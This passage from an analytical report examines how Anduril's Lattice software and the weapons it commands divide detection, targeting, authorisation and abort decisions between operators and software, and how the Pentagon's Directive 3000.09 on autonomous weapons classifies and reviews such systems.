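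A task that is already running can continue after the link is lost, because the machine has its instructions. Anduril tells developers to reconnect, but its guides don't specify what the vehicle should do in the meantime. It might carry on, circle or fly home, depending on what its maker chose. Carrying on is usually sensible during a search, since the drone can report the boats later, but during an attack it means the operator can no longer call the attack off. A weapon that always breaks off when it loses the link avoids this problem, but an enemy could then defeat it with a jammer. While the link is down, the operator's display may still show `STATUS_EXECUTING`, which was the status in the last report.

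Late delivery is another danger. Lattice can retry a task for a machine with a poor connection, so a Strike task against the boat could arrive two minutes late, when the boat is next to a ferry. In the older samples, Investigate and Shadow tasks have an expiry time, but Strike tasks don't. The newer scheduling constraints could prevent a late attack if the developer uses them.

### Cancelling a task and stopping a weapon

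When Lattice receives a request to cancel a task, it does so immediately if it hasn't yet sent the task to a machine. After that, the machine's software can accept or reject the request. If it accepts, the task ends as `STATUS_DONE_NOT_OK` with the code `ERROR_CODE_CANCELLED`. If it rejects, the task keeps its current status and gains the code `ERROR_CODE_REJECTED`. The sample error message for a rejection is "Task is already active, and cannot be cancelled."

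An older guide, Anduril's *Lifecycle*, describes a stricter rule, under which a machine "immediately stops execution" when it receives a cancellation request. The newer rule makes some sense, because a drone halfway through a landing shouldn't simply stop. Nor does the newer rule prove that any weapon rejects cancellation requests. But an operator can't assume her request has worked until the machine confirms it.

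She could also misread the answer. `ERROR_CODE_REJECTED` can mean that the machine has refused either to start a task or to stop one. The attack is off if the status next to it is `STATUS_DONE_NOT_OK` but still under way if the status is `STATUS_EXECUTING`, so a display that showed only the word "rejected" would be dangerous.

Even an accepted cancellation may come too late. In the earlier example, an interceptor needed 20 seconds to reach the quadcopter. Suppose the operator realises after 12 seconds that the target is friendly and takes 3 seconds to cancel the task, and the request takes another second to arrive. The interceptor has 4 seconds left to turn away. It can do so only if it has a working link and a built-in way to abort, and bullets and some missiles have neither.

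The machine that receives the task may also be the launcher rather than the missile. Its software could then accept the cancellation and shut down the launcher while the missile flew on. Lattice would still show the task as cancelled after the missile hit, because it doesn't allow changes to a finished task.

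## Who decides to fire in the weapons that Lattice commands?

Lattice's published task format doesn't require a person to approve a strike, so any such requirement has to come from the weapon, its display or the unit's orders. Anduril's general position is that a person decides. Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, said in Douthat's *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century* (2026), a New York Times interview, that Lattice can task a weapon to attack a target "if that's the intent of the human operator". But an operator can express that intent by ordering an attack on one drone, approving a list of ten, or switching on a rule that covers drones nobody has detected yet. Brose's statement fits all three, so finding out who decides to fire requires looking at each weapon.

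### Anvil and Roadrunner

Anvil is a small quadcopter that destroys other drones by flying into them. The Marine Corps is adding it to the counter-drone system at its bases. Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026) is the clearest government account of who controls it. In that account, the base's radar, cameras and passive sensors track the target, and Anvil then follows it by itself and intercepts it "with human operator command".

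The operator uses Lattice to defeat the drone once its track "has been designated as hostile", but the Marine Corps doesn't say who or what designates it. If the operator does, she decides both whether the drone is hostile and whether to attack it, but if a program does, she may only be agreeing with the program.

Anduril said in a 2023 release, published by ASDNews as *Anduril Announces Anvil-M Munition Variant Of Interceptor* (2023), that Anvil sends back pictures for "positive identification by a human operator". By this description, the operator has a chance to check the target, but Anvil would already be in the air before anyone had confirmed what it was chasing. This order is reasonable because a camera close to the drone gets a better view than one on the ground, but it can leave very little time. If the picture becomes clear at 200 metres and the gap is closing at 50 metres a second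 (both figures are invented), the operator has four seconds to recognise a friendly drone and call Anvil off. Neither the Marine Corps nor the release explains how the operator would do so.

The Marine Corps tested Anvil at Yuma Proving Ground on 10 March 2026 and reports that it destroyed various drones in the two smallest military size classes, but doesn't report the number of attempts. Five installations already have the wider system and have used it to deter drones without using interceptors. The Marine Corps plans to equip 34 installations by fiscal year 2033.

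Roadrunner is a faster, jet-powered interceptor that takes off and lands vertically, and its Roadrunner-M version carries an explosive warhead. Because it can come back, the decision to launch is separate from the decision to attack. An operator can send Roadrunner towards a possible threat and recall it if it isn't one, which Brose called the ability to "launch without regret" in The War Zone's *Roadrunner Reusable Anti-Air Interceptor Breaks Cover*.

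The operator has more time to decide if the interceptor launches as soon as there is a track and waits beside the target. In the earlier example, she had 30 seconds, and she would gain most of the 20 seconds the interceptor needs to reach the target. Anduril makes the same argument without the numbers, and it is one of the better arguments for giving an interceptor some autonomy in flight.

The War Zone relays Bloomberg's eyewitness account of a demonstration in Nevada in November 2023. A sensor tower spotted and tracked a target drone, and Lattice showed the test pilot pictures of it. The pilot marked the drone as hostile by hand, launched Roadrunner, and ordered the attack after Roadrunner sent back its own pictures. Roadrunner avoided hitting the drone so that it could demonstrate its landing, and a sensor on board registered a successful interception.

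A person therefore labelled the target, launched the interceptor and ordered the engagement. But this was a company demonstration with one pilot and one target. Anduril also wants a single person to launch and manage several Roadrunners, and in its publicity it promises engagements of many targets at once. At three decisions per target, ten targets would require 30 decisions. The operator would have to leave some of them to the software, combine them or get help, and the demonstration doesn't show which.

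Once the operator orders an attack, Roadrunner guides itself. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said that its onboard sensors and computer find the target and calculate the path. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, an independent reference work, also describes Roadrunner-M as attacking an identified target on the operator's command, or returning if the mission is aborted. It isn't clear from either source whether the operator can still stop it in the last seconds. In 2025 Anduril called Roadrunner an "operator-supervised Autonomous Air Vehicle", according to SOFX's *Anduril Begins Mass Production of Roadrunner Interceptor Drone* (2025). That is close to a legal term in Directive 3000.09, but a product description doesn't determine the weapon's legal category.

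### Pulsar

Pulsar is a family of jammers that disrupt drones with radio energy. Brose told Douthat that Pulsar had protected American bases and aircraft in the war with Iran. He described it as the first layer of a base's defence, with interceptors for whatever the jamming fails to stop. He said it aims at particular threats rather than filling the whole area with noise.

It is much less clear who approves jamming than who approves an interception. Company executives told Breaking Defense (2024) that Pulsar uses AI to identify new threats and devise defences against them within hours or days, but this describes how countermeasures are developed, not who decides to use them. A smaller version, Pulsar-L, works "autonomously so that the user can keep their eyes on the battlefield", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Introduces Pulsar-L*. It can operate alone or through Lattice.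 A soldier watching the battlefield is probably not approving each transmission, though she may have authorised them all when she switched the jammer on.

Jammers arguably need less strict control than explosive weapons, whose effects can't be undone. A soldier can switch a jammer off, and a friendly drone may then recover. But jamming can bring a drone down on people below it, or cut the link to a friendly drone that is carrying out an attack.

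### The Army's fire-control software

On 10 November 2025, Anduril announced that the Army had chosen Lattice for its Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver programme. The programme's parent system connects air-defence sensors, weapons and command posts in one network (DefenseScoop, *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program*, 2025). Lattice is to provide fire control against drones. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said the software has to serve a platoon leader on the move as well as the commander of a base. A platoon leader in a vehicle will usually have fewer people than a base commander to question a label the software assigns.

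According to Defense-Aerospace's *Anduril Wins Army Counter-UAS Fire-Control Competition*, the chosen software computes firing solutions (how a weapon can hit a target) and "recommends or assigns effectors". The operator has to accept a recommended pairing of weapon and target, whereas an assigned pairing is already made when she first sees it. The weapon could still wait for her order in either case, so the phrase leaves unclear who authorises the shot.

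The live-fire evidence comes from a seven-day trial at Yuma. In its release, reprinted as Joint Forces News' *Anduril Selected for US Army IBCS-M Programme* (2025), Anduril reports that Lattice connected a new sensor and a new weapon within hours and achieved four kills out of four. Four shots are too few to establish a hit rate, since a system that hits half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting all four. In the release, Anduril doesn't mention any friendly aircraft in the trial, or say who approved the shots or whether the four targets came together. The result is therefore evidence that the connected equipment can hit drones, but not that the operator can tell which ones to hit.

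The release also says that a single operator can "manage multiple threats simultaneously". In its account, the trade site NextGen Defense wrote "engage" instead of "manage" and said that Lattice intercepted drones "autonomously". Managing is a weaker claim, because an operator can manage ten drones by jamming two, watching seven and shooting at one. Even if one operator engages several threats at once, the release doesn't say whether each target needs its own approval or one approval can cover a group.

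When ten drones arrived together in the earlier example, the operator had three seconds for each. Approving the whole group at once would save her some button presses, but it wouldn't give her longer to check each label, so she could gain time only by skipping checks.

Suppose the software labels all ten as hostile, each label has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one group approval in five would include at least one wrong target. Approving the targets separately would give her ten opportunities to notice a mistake, though the labels would be no more accurate. If she noticed one, she could withhold that shot without delaying the other nine. A group approval could work almost as well if the display let her quickly remove one track from the group.

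In a third arrangement, the operator gives the advance permission described earlier, which covers drones that haven't yet appeared. She can't check their labels first, but this may be the only arrangement fast enough against a dense attack.

The Army held a larger trial in Lithuania in May 2026. The U.S. Army's *Defeating the swarm* describes live-fire tests against drones there, in a project that uses AI-enabled command and control. According to *Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain*, a critical article from Free Press, Lattice connected more than 30 sensors and weapons, of which the Army evaluated 12. The article reports successful interceptions but doesn't specify how many targets each approval covered.

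### Is Lattice meant to be faster than human decisions?

Free Press also attributes to Anduril an "explicit framing" of Lattice as "faster than human decision loops", but doesn't quote a company document that uses the phrase. Anduril's November release uses "human decision loops" to describe the attacking drones, which strike before those loops close. The release also uses "machine speed", in a sentence about how quickly the Army's infrastructure should evolve.

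The critics' worry doesn't depend on the misattributed wording, however. According to the same release, current systems can't "execute kill-chain decisions at the speed required", which implies that Lattice can. (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from detection to attack.) Brose went further in the interview with Douthat, saying that air defence has to complete the whole chain in seconds, too fast for people to keep up. If he means this literally, a person can't approve each shot in the most intense attacks and has to decide earlier, by approving a group of shots or setting a rule.

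The Marine Corps describes a human command before Anvil intercepts, and the pilot in the Roadrunner demonstration gave one. Free Press therefore goes too far in concluding that a system that acts before a human can intervene, or that needs human approval only as a formality, is "not a hypothetical" but the architecture itself. But Free Press is right that approval can become a formality when the software has already done the rest, and Anduril's statements about speed give a reason to expect pressure toward that.

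### Bolt-M and Altius

Bolt-M is a quadcopter that a soldier can carry and then crash into a target on the ground. Anduril says it leaves the operator to decide "where to look, what to follow, how to engage, and when to strike" (ASDNews, *Anduril Unveils Bolt & Bolt-M*, 2024). This is the most detailed division of labour the company gives for any of these weapons.

The War Zone's *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective* describes an operator who sends the drone to an area and watches its video. When she sees a target, she draws a box around it on the touchscreen, and the drone follows it without further steering. She can switch to another target, keep the drone at a distance, and set the angle of attack and how the warhead detonates. Then she orders the strike. Brose likewise told Aviation Today (2024) that an operator's command comes before the strike.

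The software may also help the operator find targets, as the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* lists automatic target detection among the Bolt drone's features. But tracking an object does not identify it. If the operator draws the box around an ambulance by mistake, good tracking will take the drone to the ambulance. The likely targets include people on foot and light vehicles, which don't carry the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment that many military aircraft do, so identification depends heavily on how the operator interprets the video.

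Her control also ends at some point during the attack. The War Zone reports that she can intervene "at least till the attack order is finalized", and that the drone can complete its final run after losing the radio link. This makes the weapon harder to jam, and small drones often lose contact as they dive behind buildings and hills. But if a child walks up to the vehicle after the link is lost, nobody can stop the attack. A human therefore decides whether Bolt-M strikes, but may have no control over it in the seconds afterwards. The same is true of a bullet or an artillery shell, although neither steers itself towards a moving target.

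Anduril's other attack drone, Altius, is a larger, winged aircraft that launches from a tube. The company's statement about the four decisions was about Bolt-M, so it isn't evidence of who chooses Altius's targets or approves its strikes.

### Fury

The YFQ-44A Fury is an uncrewed jet that will fly with piloted fighters. Anduril won the Air Force's contract for such aircraft weeks before 20 July 2026, according to Novelly (2026), in *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters*. The question of who approves the Fury's shots therefore now applies to an aircraft the Air Force is buying.

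Before Fury's first flight, Anduril vice president Diem Salmon said, "There is no stick and throttle" (Losey, 2025, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*). The aircraft was to take off, follow a planned route and land at the push of a button while people on the ground watched. Salmon was describing how Fury is piloted, which is separate from who decides to fire. An aircraft that flies itself may still need permission for every missile, and software can choose the targets even when a person steers by hand.

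Brose told Douthat that Fury conducts operations and fires weapons under human supervision. "Supervision" could mean that a pilot approves each shot or that she can veto it. He also argued for keeping that pilot in a nearby fighter, because an enemy may jam the link to a distant command centre. She might command three to five robotic aircraft while flying her own. One of his reasons for needing her is that the machines aren't yet advanced enough to operate unsupervised, and that reason could disappear as they improve. He also mentioned the ethical use of the technology, a reason that wouldn't disappear in the same way.

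Gerald Mako, writing from outside the company, makes a stronger statement in *Compliance by Design I* (2026), a post on the Lieber Institute's military-law site at West Point. He writes that Lattice breaks the operator's intent into tasks for the aircraft but "only proposes actions", and that it doesn't independently authorise or carry out lethal force. If he is right, a person has to approve before Fury fires.

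Mako also calls the arrangement "human-on-the-loop", although software that only proposes must wait for approval, which would put the human in the loop. He may be using the phrase loosely. But his post doesn't quote an Air Force rule that would settle the question, and the trials he describes, including a flight that switched between two companies' software, concerned flying and tasking. The views are his own, not the Army's. He also warns that automation bias remains a risk and that a secretive supplier could limit legal review.

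The Air Force statements in Losey don't settle the question. The service's secretary, Troy Meink, spoke about the date of the first flight. The Air Force wants at least 1,000 robotic wingmen for strikes, reconnaissance, jamming and use as decoys, but that doesn't tell us who authorises a strike. Mako's sentence is therefore best treated as an outside analyst's description of the design that the government has so far not confirmed.

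### Lanternfish

The undersea exercise Lanternfish shows how tasks were divided between the system and the operator at a step before firing. A sonar track reached a Navy operator through Lattice. Anduril's release, published by Seapower, calls this an "operator-free alert system" because nobody had to pass the warning on by hand. The sonar also classified the underwater vehicles, but deciding how to respond was still up to the operator. Anduril claims to have demonstrated the chain "from detection to alert", which stops before an engagement.

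Automating the alert is less risky than automating the response, because a false alert wastes an operator's attention but doesn't sink a vessel. People controlled the response in the exercise, but the release argues for harbour defences that respond to threats "at machine speed", in contrast to defences "built around humans". This sales argument points towards automating more of the response.

The table shows how each system divides the steps between people and software. The word in brackets shows whether the account comes from the company, the government or an outside source, such as a journalist or analyst. "Unknown" means that these sources don't specify whether a person or software performs the step.

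| System | Detects | Classifies or labels | Selects the target | Authorises | Guides | Aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil | Base sensors (government) | Operator checks pictures (company); who labels the track hostile is unknown | Unknown | Operator (government) | Anvil (company) | Unknown |
| Roadrunner-M | Sensor tower (outside) | Test pilot (outside) | Test pilot (outside) | Test pilot (outside) | Roadrunner (company) | Operator can recall it (company); final seconds unknown |
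| Pulsar | Pulsar (company) | Pulsar's AI (company) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Army fire control | Connected sensors (company) | Unknown | Unknown; software recommends or assigns the weapon (outside) | Unknown | Software computes the firing solution (outside) | Unknown |
| Bolt-M | Operator, by video (outside); software may help (outside) | Unknown | Operator (company) | Operator (company) | Bolt-M (company) | Operator, until the attack order is final (outside); afterwards unknown |
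| Fury | Lattice combines sensor data (outside) | Lattice (outside) | Lattice proposes actions (outside) | A person, by implication (outside); no government statement | Aircraft flies itself (company); weapon guidance unknown | Unknown |
| Lanternfish | Sonar (company) | Sonar (company) | Unknown | Navy operator decides on the response (company) | No engagement reported | No engagement reported |

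## What does Directive 3000.09 require, and how is it being revised?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target, which remains unclear for several of the systems in the table above. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The rewritten text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers lethal and non-lethal weapons, including those that work without physical impact, so it can cover a jammer. It doesn't apply to unarmed drones, cyber weapons, mines or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

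### A duty to leave room for judgment

The directive's central rule requires the armed services to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

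Judgment is also broader than control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the rule concerns human decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require anyone to control it by hand. Suppose a commander checks that no friendly aircraft are due for an hour and then switches on a gun that fires by itself at incoming drones. She has judged when and where to use it, even though software picks each target. Whether that is enough judgment depends on what "appropriate" means.

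Under the rule's firmer limits, a weapon must complete each engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. For example, an interceptor that chases a drone past the edge of its permitted area must turn back or request the operator's input.

However well the weapon is designed, the people who authorise or operate it must also use it with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

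### Who selected the target?

An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

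A weapon with a human on the loop can therefore still be autonomous. The Congressional Research Service equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and supervised autonomous weapons with a human on the loop, but these terms correspond only roughly. A fire-and-forget missile that homes in on an operator's chosen target is semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back, because the classification depends on who chose the target.

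In a semi-autonomous weapon, software can find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones she selects, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. The operator only has to decide which targets to select. The definition sets no minimum time for that decision, so an operator who hurriedly accepts the top item on a list has still selected the target.

The directive also defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what the military intends them to engage, so some weapons could meet both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that some weapons can already work autonomously and are semi-autonomous only through doctrine and policy. A new order or a changed setting could then move a weapon between categories without any change to the hardware.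 The directive partly guards against this by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous for review, and by barring regional commanders from using a weapon in a way that would need senior approval unless they have that approval.

### A group or a class of targets

An operator can select a specific target group instead of individual targets. The group must be a discrete set, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks. A general class, or a type such as one model of tank, doesn't qualify.

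Ten quadcopters that an operator sees on her screen and selects together could be a specific target group. An order to attack "every quadcopter that crosses the fence tonight" covers a class, because nobody yet knows which aircraft it will include. A weapon that carries out that order without further human approval is selecting its own targets, so it is autonomous regardless of the commander's rank.

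A group that changes after the operator has selected it is harder to classify. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive leaves unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The answer should arguably depend on whether the drones can still tell the selected tanks from others of the same model. If they can't, they are attacking a class of target rather than the specific tanks the operator selected. Likewise, if an eleventh quadcopter joins the ten and the software confuses it with one of them, the weapon may attack one that no operator selected.

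### Screens, training and tests

The directive requires the operator's controls to be easy for a trained operator to understand, for instance by showing which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The controls must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources.

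The directive sets no limit on how many targets one operator may handle and does not require a display to show how certain an identification is. In the earlier example with ten drones, a display could follow all three rules and still leave the operator three seconds for each drone. A strict reviewer could object that three seconds may not be enough for the informed decisions the rules are meant to allow, but could not cite a number in the directive to support the objection.

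The services must certify that operators are trained to exercise this judgment. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy interference.

Testing must also be realistic, with an adversary who adapts, and must look for unanticipated behaviour. After a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, engineers must check that any new software hasn't degraded critical safety features and look for new "operating states", meaning new conditions that the system can be in.

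Suppose a counter-drone system has three states: tracking, awaiting approval and engaging. An update lets it go straight from tracking to engaging, without the operator's approval, when many drones arrive at once. Under the directive, a change to the routes between states may require a new operational test of the whole system, even if the change adds no new state. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, decides whether the test is needed. According to the Congressional Research Service, a system that changes its operating state through machine learning would also have to be tested again.

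### Who needs senior review?

Some autonomous weapons need senior review in addition to the usual tests and legal checks. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

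Early research falls outside the process, as Horowitz told reporters. Exercises and experiments with a finished prototype do too, because "fielding" means operational use. But if a unit starts to rely on the prototype in operations, that counts as fielding, regardless of the term used in the purchasing programme.

The directive includes a flow chart for determining whether a weapon needs review. The first question is whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or the military intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous system. The next three questions correspond to the other exemptions in paragraph 1.2.d. If any answer is yes, the weapon follows the ordinary purchasing rules. If every answer is no, it goes to the three officials, and if they refuse, the department may not develop or field it.

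| Exempt weapon | Permitted targets | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | People or materiel | It has no mode in which the military intends it to work autonomously |
| Operator-supervised weapon defending an installation or a crewed platform | Materiel only | Local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks; the installation or platform must have people on it |
| Operator-supervised weapon defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels | Materiel only | The vehicles or vessels must be on operational deployment |
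| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force | Materiel only | It must follow the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons |

The second exemption matters most for the defence of bases. To qualify, a weapon must attack only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people), defend against a time-critical or saturation attack, and have an operator who can intervene. The directive defines neither "time-critical" nor "saturation". Ten drones arriving together would probably count as a saturation attack, but one slow drone with several minutes' warning might not count as either kind.

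The 2023 rewrite widened this exemption to cover networked defence, in which the weapon is away from the base it protects. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon may still fire if the network fails and its remote operator can no longer see what is happening. That reading is doubtful because the exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to intervene even when the weapon fails, and the directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. But the directive has no separate rule for a lost link, so officials would have to decide for each weapon whether it must stop firing.

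The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and it is looser because it doesn't require a time-critical or saturation attack. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. He also found the restriction to materiel targets vague, since enemy tanks usually have crews inside.

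An exempt weapon must still meet the rules on design, testing and legal review. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that purchasing rules require officials to document, before development and again before fielding, why a weapon is exempt. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval.

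Before development, the reviewers check whether the design and plans let people exercise appropriate judgment, how they address risks to anything that isn't a target, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, the reviewers need evidence that the controls and training work in practice. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the data or surroundings that could cause failures, and engineers must have shown that they can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

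The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole senior review "in cases of urgent military need", if one of the under secretaries involved or the vice chairman requests it. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. The waiver covers only the review, so the weapon must still be designed for human judgment and tested. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

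It isn't publicly known how often the Pentagon has used the process. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Congress has since required an annual report to its defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

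### What is an appropriate level of judgment?

The campaign group Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides. It would prefer the directive to require "meaningful human control". It also criticised the Pentagon for deleting several references to control in 2023. A Pentagon official replied that one of those deletions was for technical accuracy, and that the word "control" had raised questions about its meaning and how it differs from judgment.

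The American government's main answer, in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. The level can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

The government is right that one fixed level would work badly. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a crew planning to strike a parked lorry may have hours. A rule strict enough for the strike on the lorry could keep the ship's crew from firing in time. But this doesn't answer the objection about who decides. The three officials set the level for weapons that need senior review, while the service that develops or buys an exempt weapon largely sets the level for it. The directive doesn't require the officials or the service to publish the level they chose or their reasons,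 so two services could give operators of the same interceptor very different amounts of time and both claim to comply.

"Meaningful human control" would also be ambiguous, since "meaningful" needs a definition as much as "appropriate" does. The larger disagreement is over whether to ban some weapons outright. Human Rights Watch wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and any that inherently operate without meaningful human control. The directive allows both kinds if they meet its requirements and pass review.

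Human Rights Watch also worries about the new definition of "unintended engagement", the kind of accident the directive is meant to prevent. The 2012 text referred to force that damaged unintended people or objects, while the 2023 text refers to force used against them. The group fears this leaves out bystanders harmed in an attack on the right target. The Pentagon official said the aim was to broaden the definition, and the new wording does include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An attack on a friendly helicopter that the software had labelled hostile would count under either version.

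### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the Defense Secretary's other title since September 2025) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also ordered a review every year.

The revised directive has to account for rapid changes in AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also rigorous testing and AI that people can control. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An operator on the loop has that ability, so the definition wouldn't require her to approve each attack. The memorandum doesn't mention "appropriate levels of human judgment",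 so it leaves open whether the Pentagon should keep the phrase.

No revised directive had become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, and it is still in force unless the Pentagon has replaced it without an announcement. Missing the deadline didn't cancel that version, since a directive can run for up to ten years. By law, the Secretary must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but that notice doesn't have to be public.

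The Pentagon has moved faster on buying and organising. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September to speed up approvals of counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Two days later, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone work together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. None of the milestones listed in the article concerns the directive.

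While the revision was pending, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text does not require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can operate without a human in the loop. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that taking people out of decisions to kill would make war easier to start. Horowitz, who has left the Pentagon, was less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he still thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

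Just Security argues for a narrower update that keeps the existing categories. It would set clearer limits on a specific target group and cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps by themselves, as well as networks in which the autonomy isn't in any single weapon. Covering these networks could matter a great deal, because the current definitions apply to a "weapon system", while a network may divide detection, selection and firing among several machines.

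### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, which is separate from the directive, sets out how the armed forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, so public knowledge of it comes from a June Bloomberg News report, which NDTV republished.

According to Bloomberg, the doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop, where a person initiates actions. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is close to having a human on the loop. The chapter adds that fast wars and rivals' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for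 following the law of war.

The passage is a forecast and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. It is consistent with the directive, which already permits autonomous weapons. But it is evidence that military planners think they may eventually stop requiring human approval, and whoever rewrites the directive will probably have read it.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". If "AI" is read broadly, this is hard to reconcile with older air defences such as Patriot and Aegis, which often have an automatic mode in which the computer picks targets and fires, as Breaking Defense noted in 2023. The statement can be accurate if those computers don't count as AI, but then it gives little information about autonomy.

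### The Senate's provisions

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence authorization act that would put much of the directive into law. The Pentagon, which can revise the directive itself, could not change those provisions once they were law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the draft as largely supportive of autonomous weapons, whose uses the committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize".

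The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds "ultimate human responsibility". It also sets out what a weapon must provide:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an engagement
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The records would be especially useful after a mistake, because investigators could see why the software chose a target as well as who pressed the button. The draft would also create a store of reports on failures and near misses, make the senior review a legal requirement, and bar the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it still doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. For example, an operator with three seconds for each target could meet the requirements listed above if she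 had a working stop button.

The testing provisions also depend on the office of the chief weapons tester. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The House committee's version instructs the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the detail to the department.

Neither version had become law by late November. Negotiators were still working on a combined text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, and the autonomous weapons provisions could still change or be dropped. If Congress doesn't pass the act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the next Congress has to start again. Democrats will control both chambers in that Congress, and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate provisions, is in line to chair the committee, according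 to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

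## Which of the directive's categories does Lattice fall into?

Lattice has no category of its own because the directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. The same software can leave target selection to an operator at one base and automate it at another. It can also command a jammer, which is subject to looser rules under the directive than an explosive interceptor. The category therefore depends on the weapon, its settings and what it is used for.

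### Four ways to run the same system

The table applies the Department of Defense directive to four arrangements of the earlier air base example, in which Lattice is connected to a radar, a camera and a rack of interceptors that destroy drones. The classifications are an interpretation of the directive's text, not Pentagon rulings.

| Arrangement | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
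| The operator approves a named group | Semi-autonomous, if the group is a discrete set | No |
| The system attacks any drone that enters a zone unless the operator stops it, to defend a base | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if the exemption for local defence applies |
| The same mode, used to attack | Operator-supervised autonomous, or simply autonomous if the operator can't step in | Yes, unless an earlier approval covers it or the deputy secretary waives the review |

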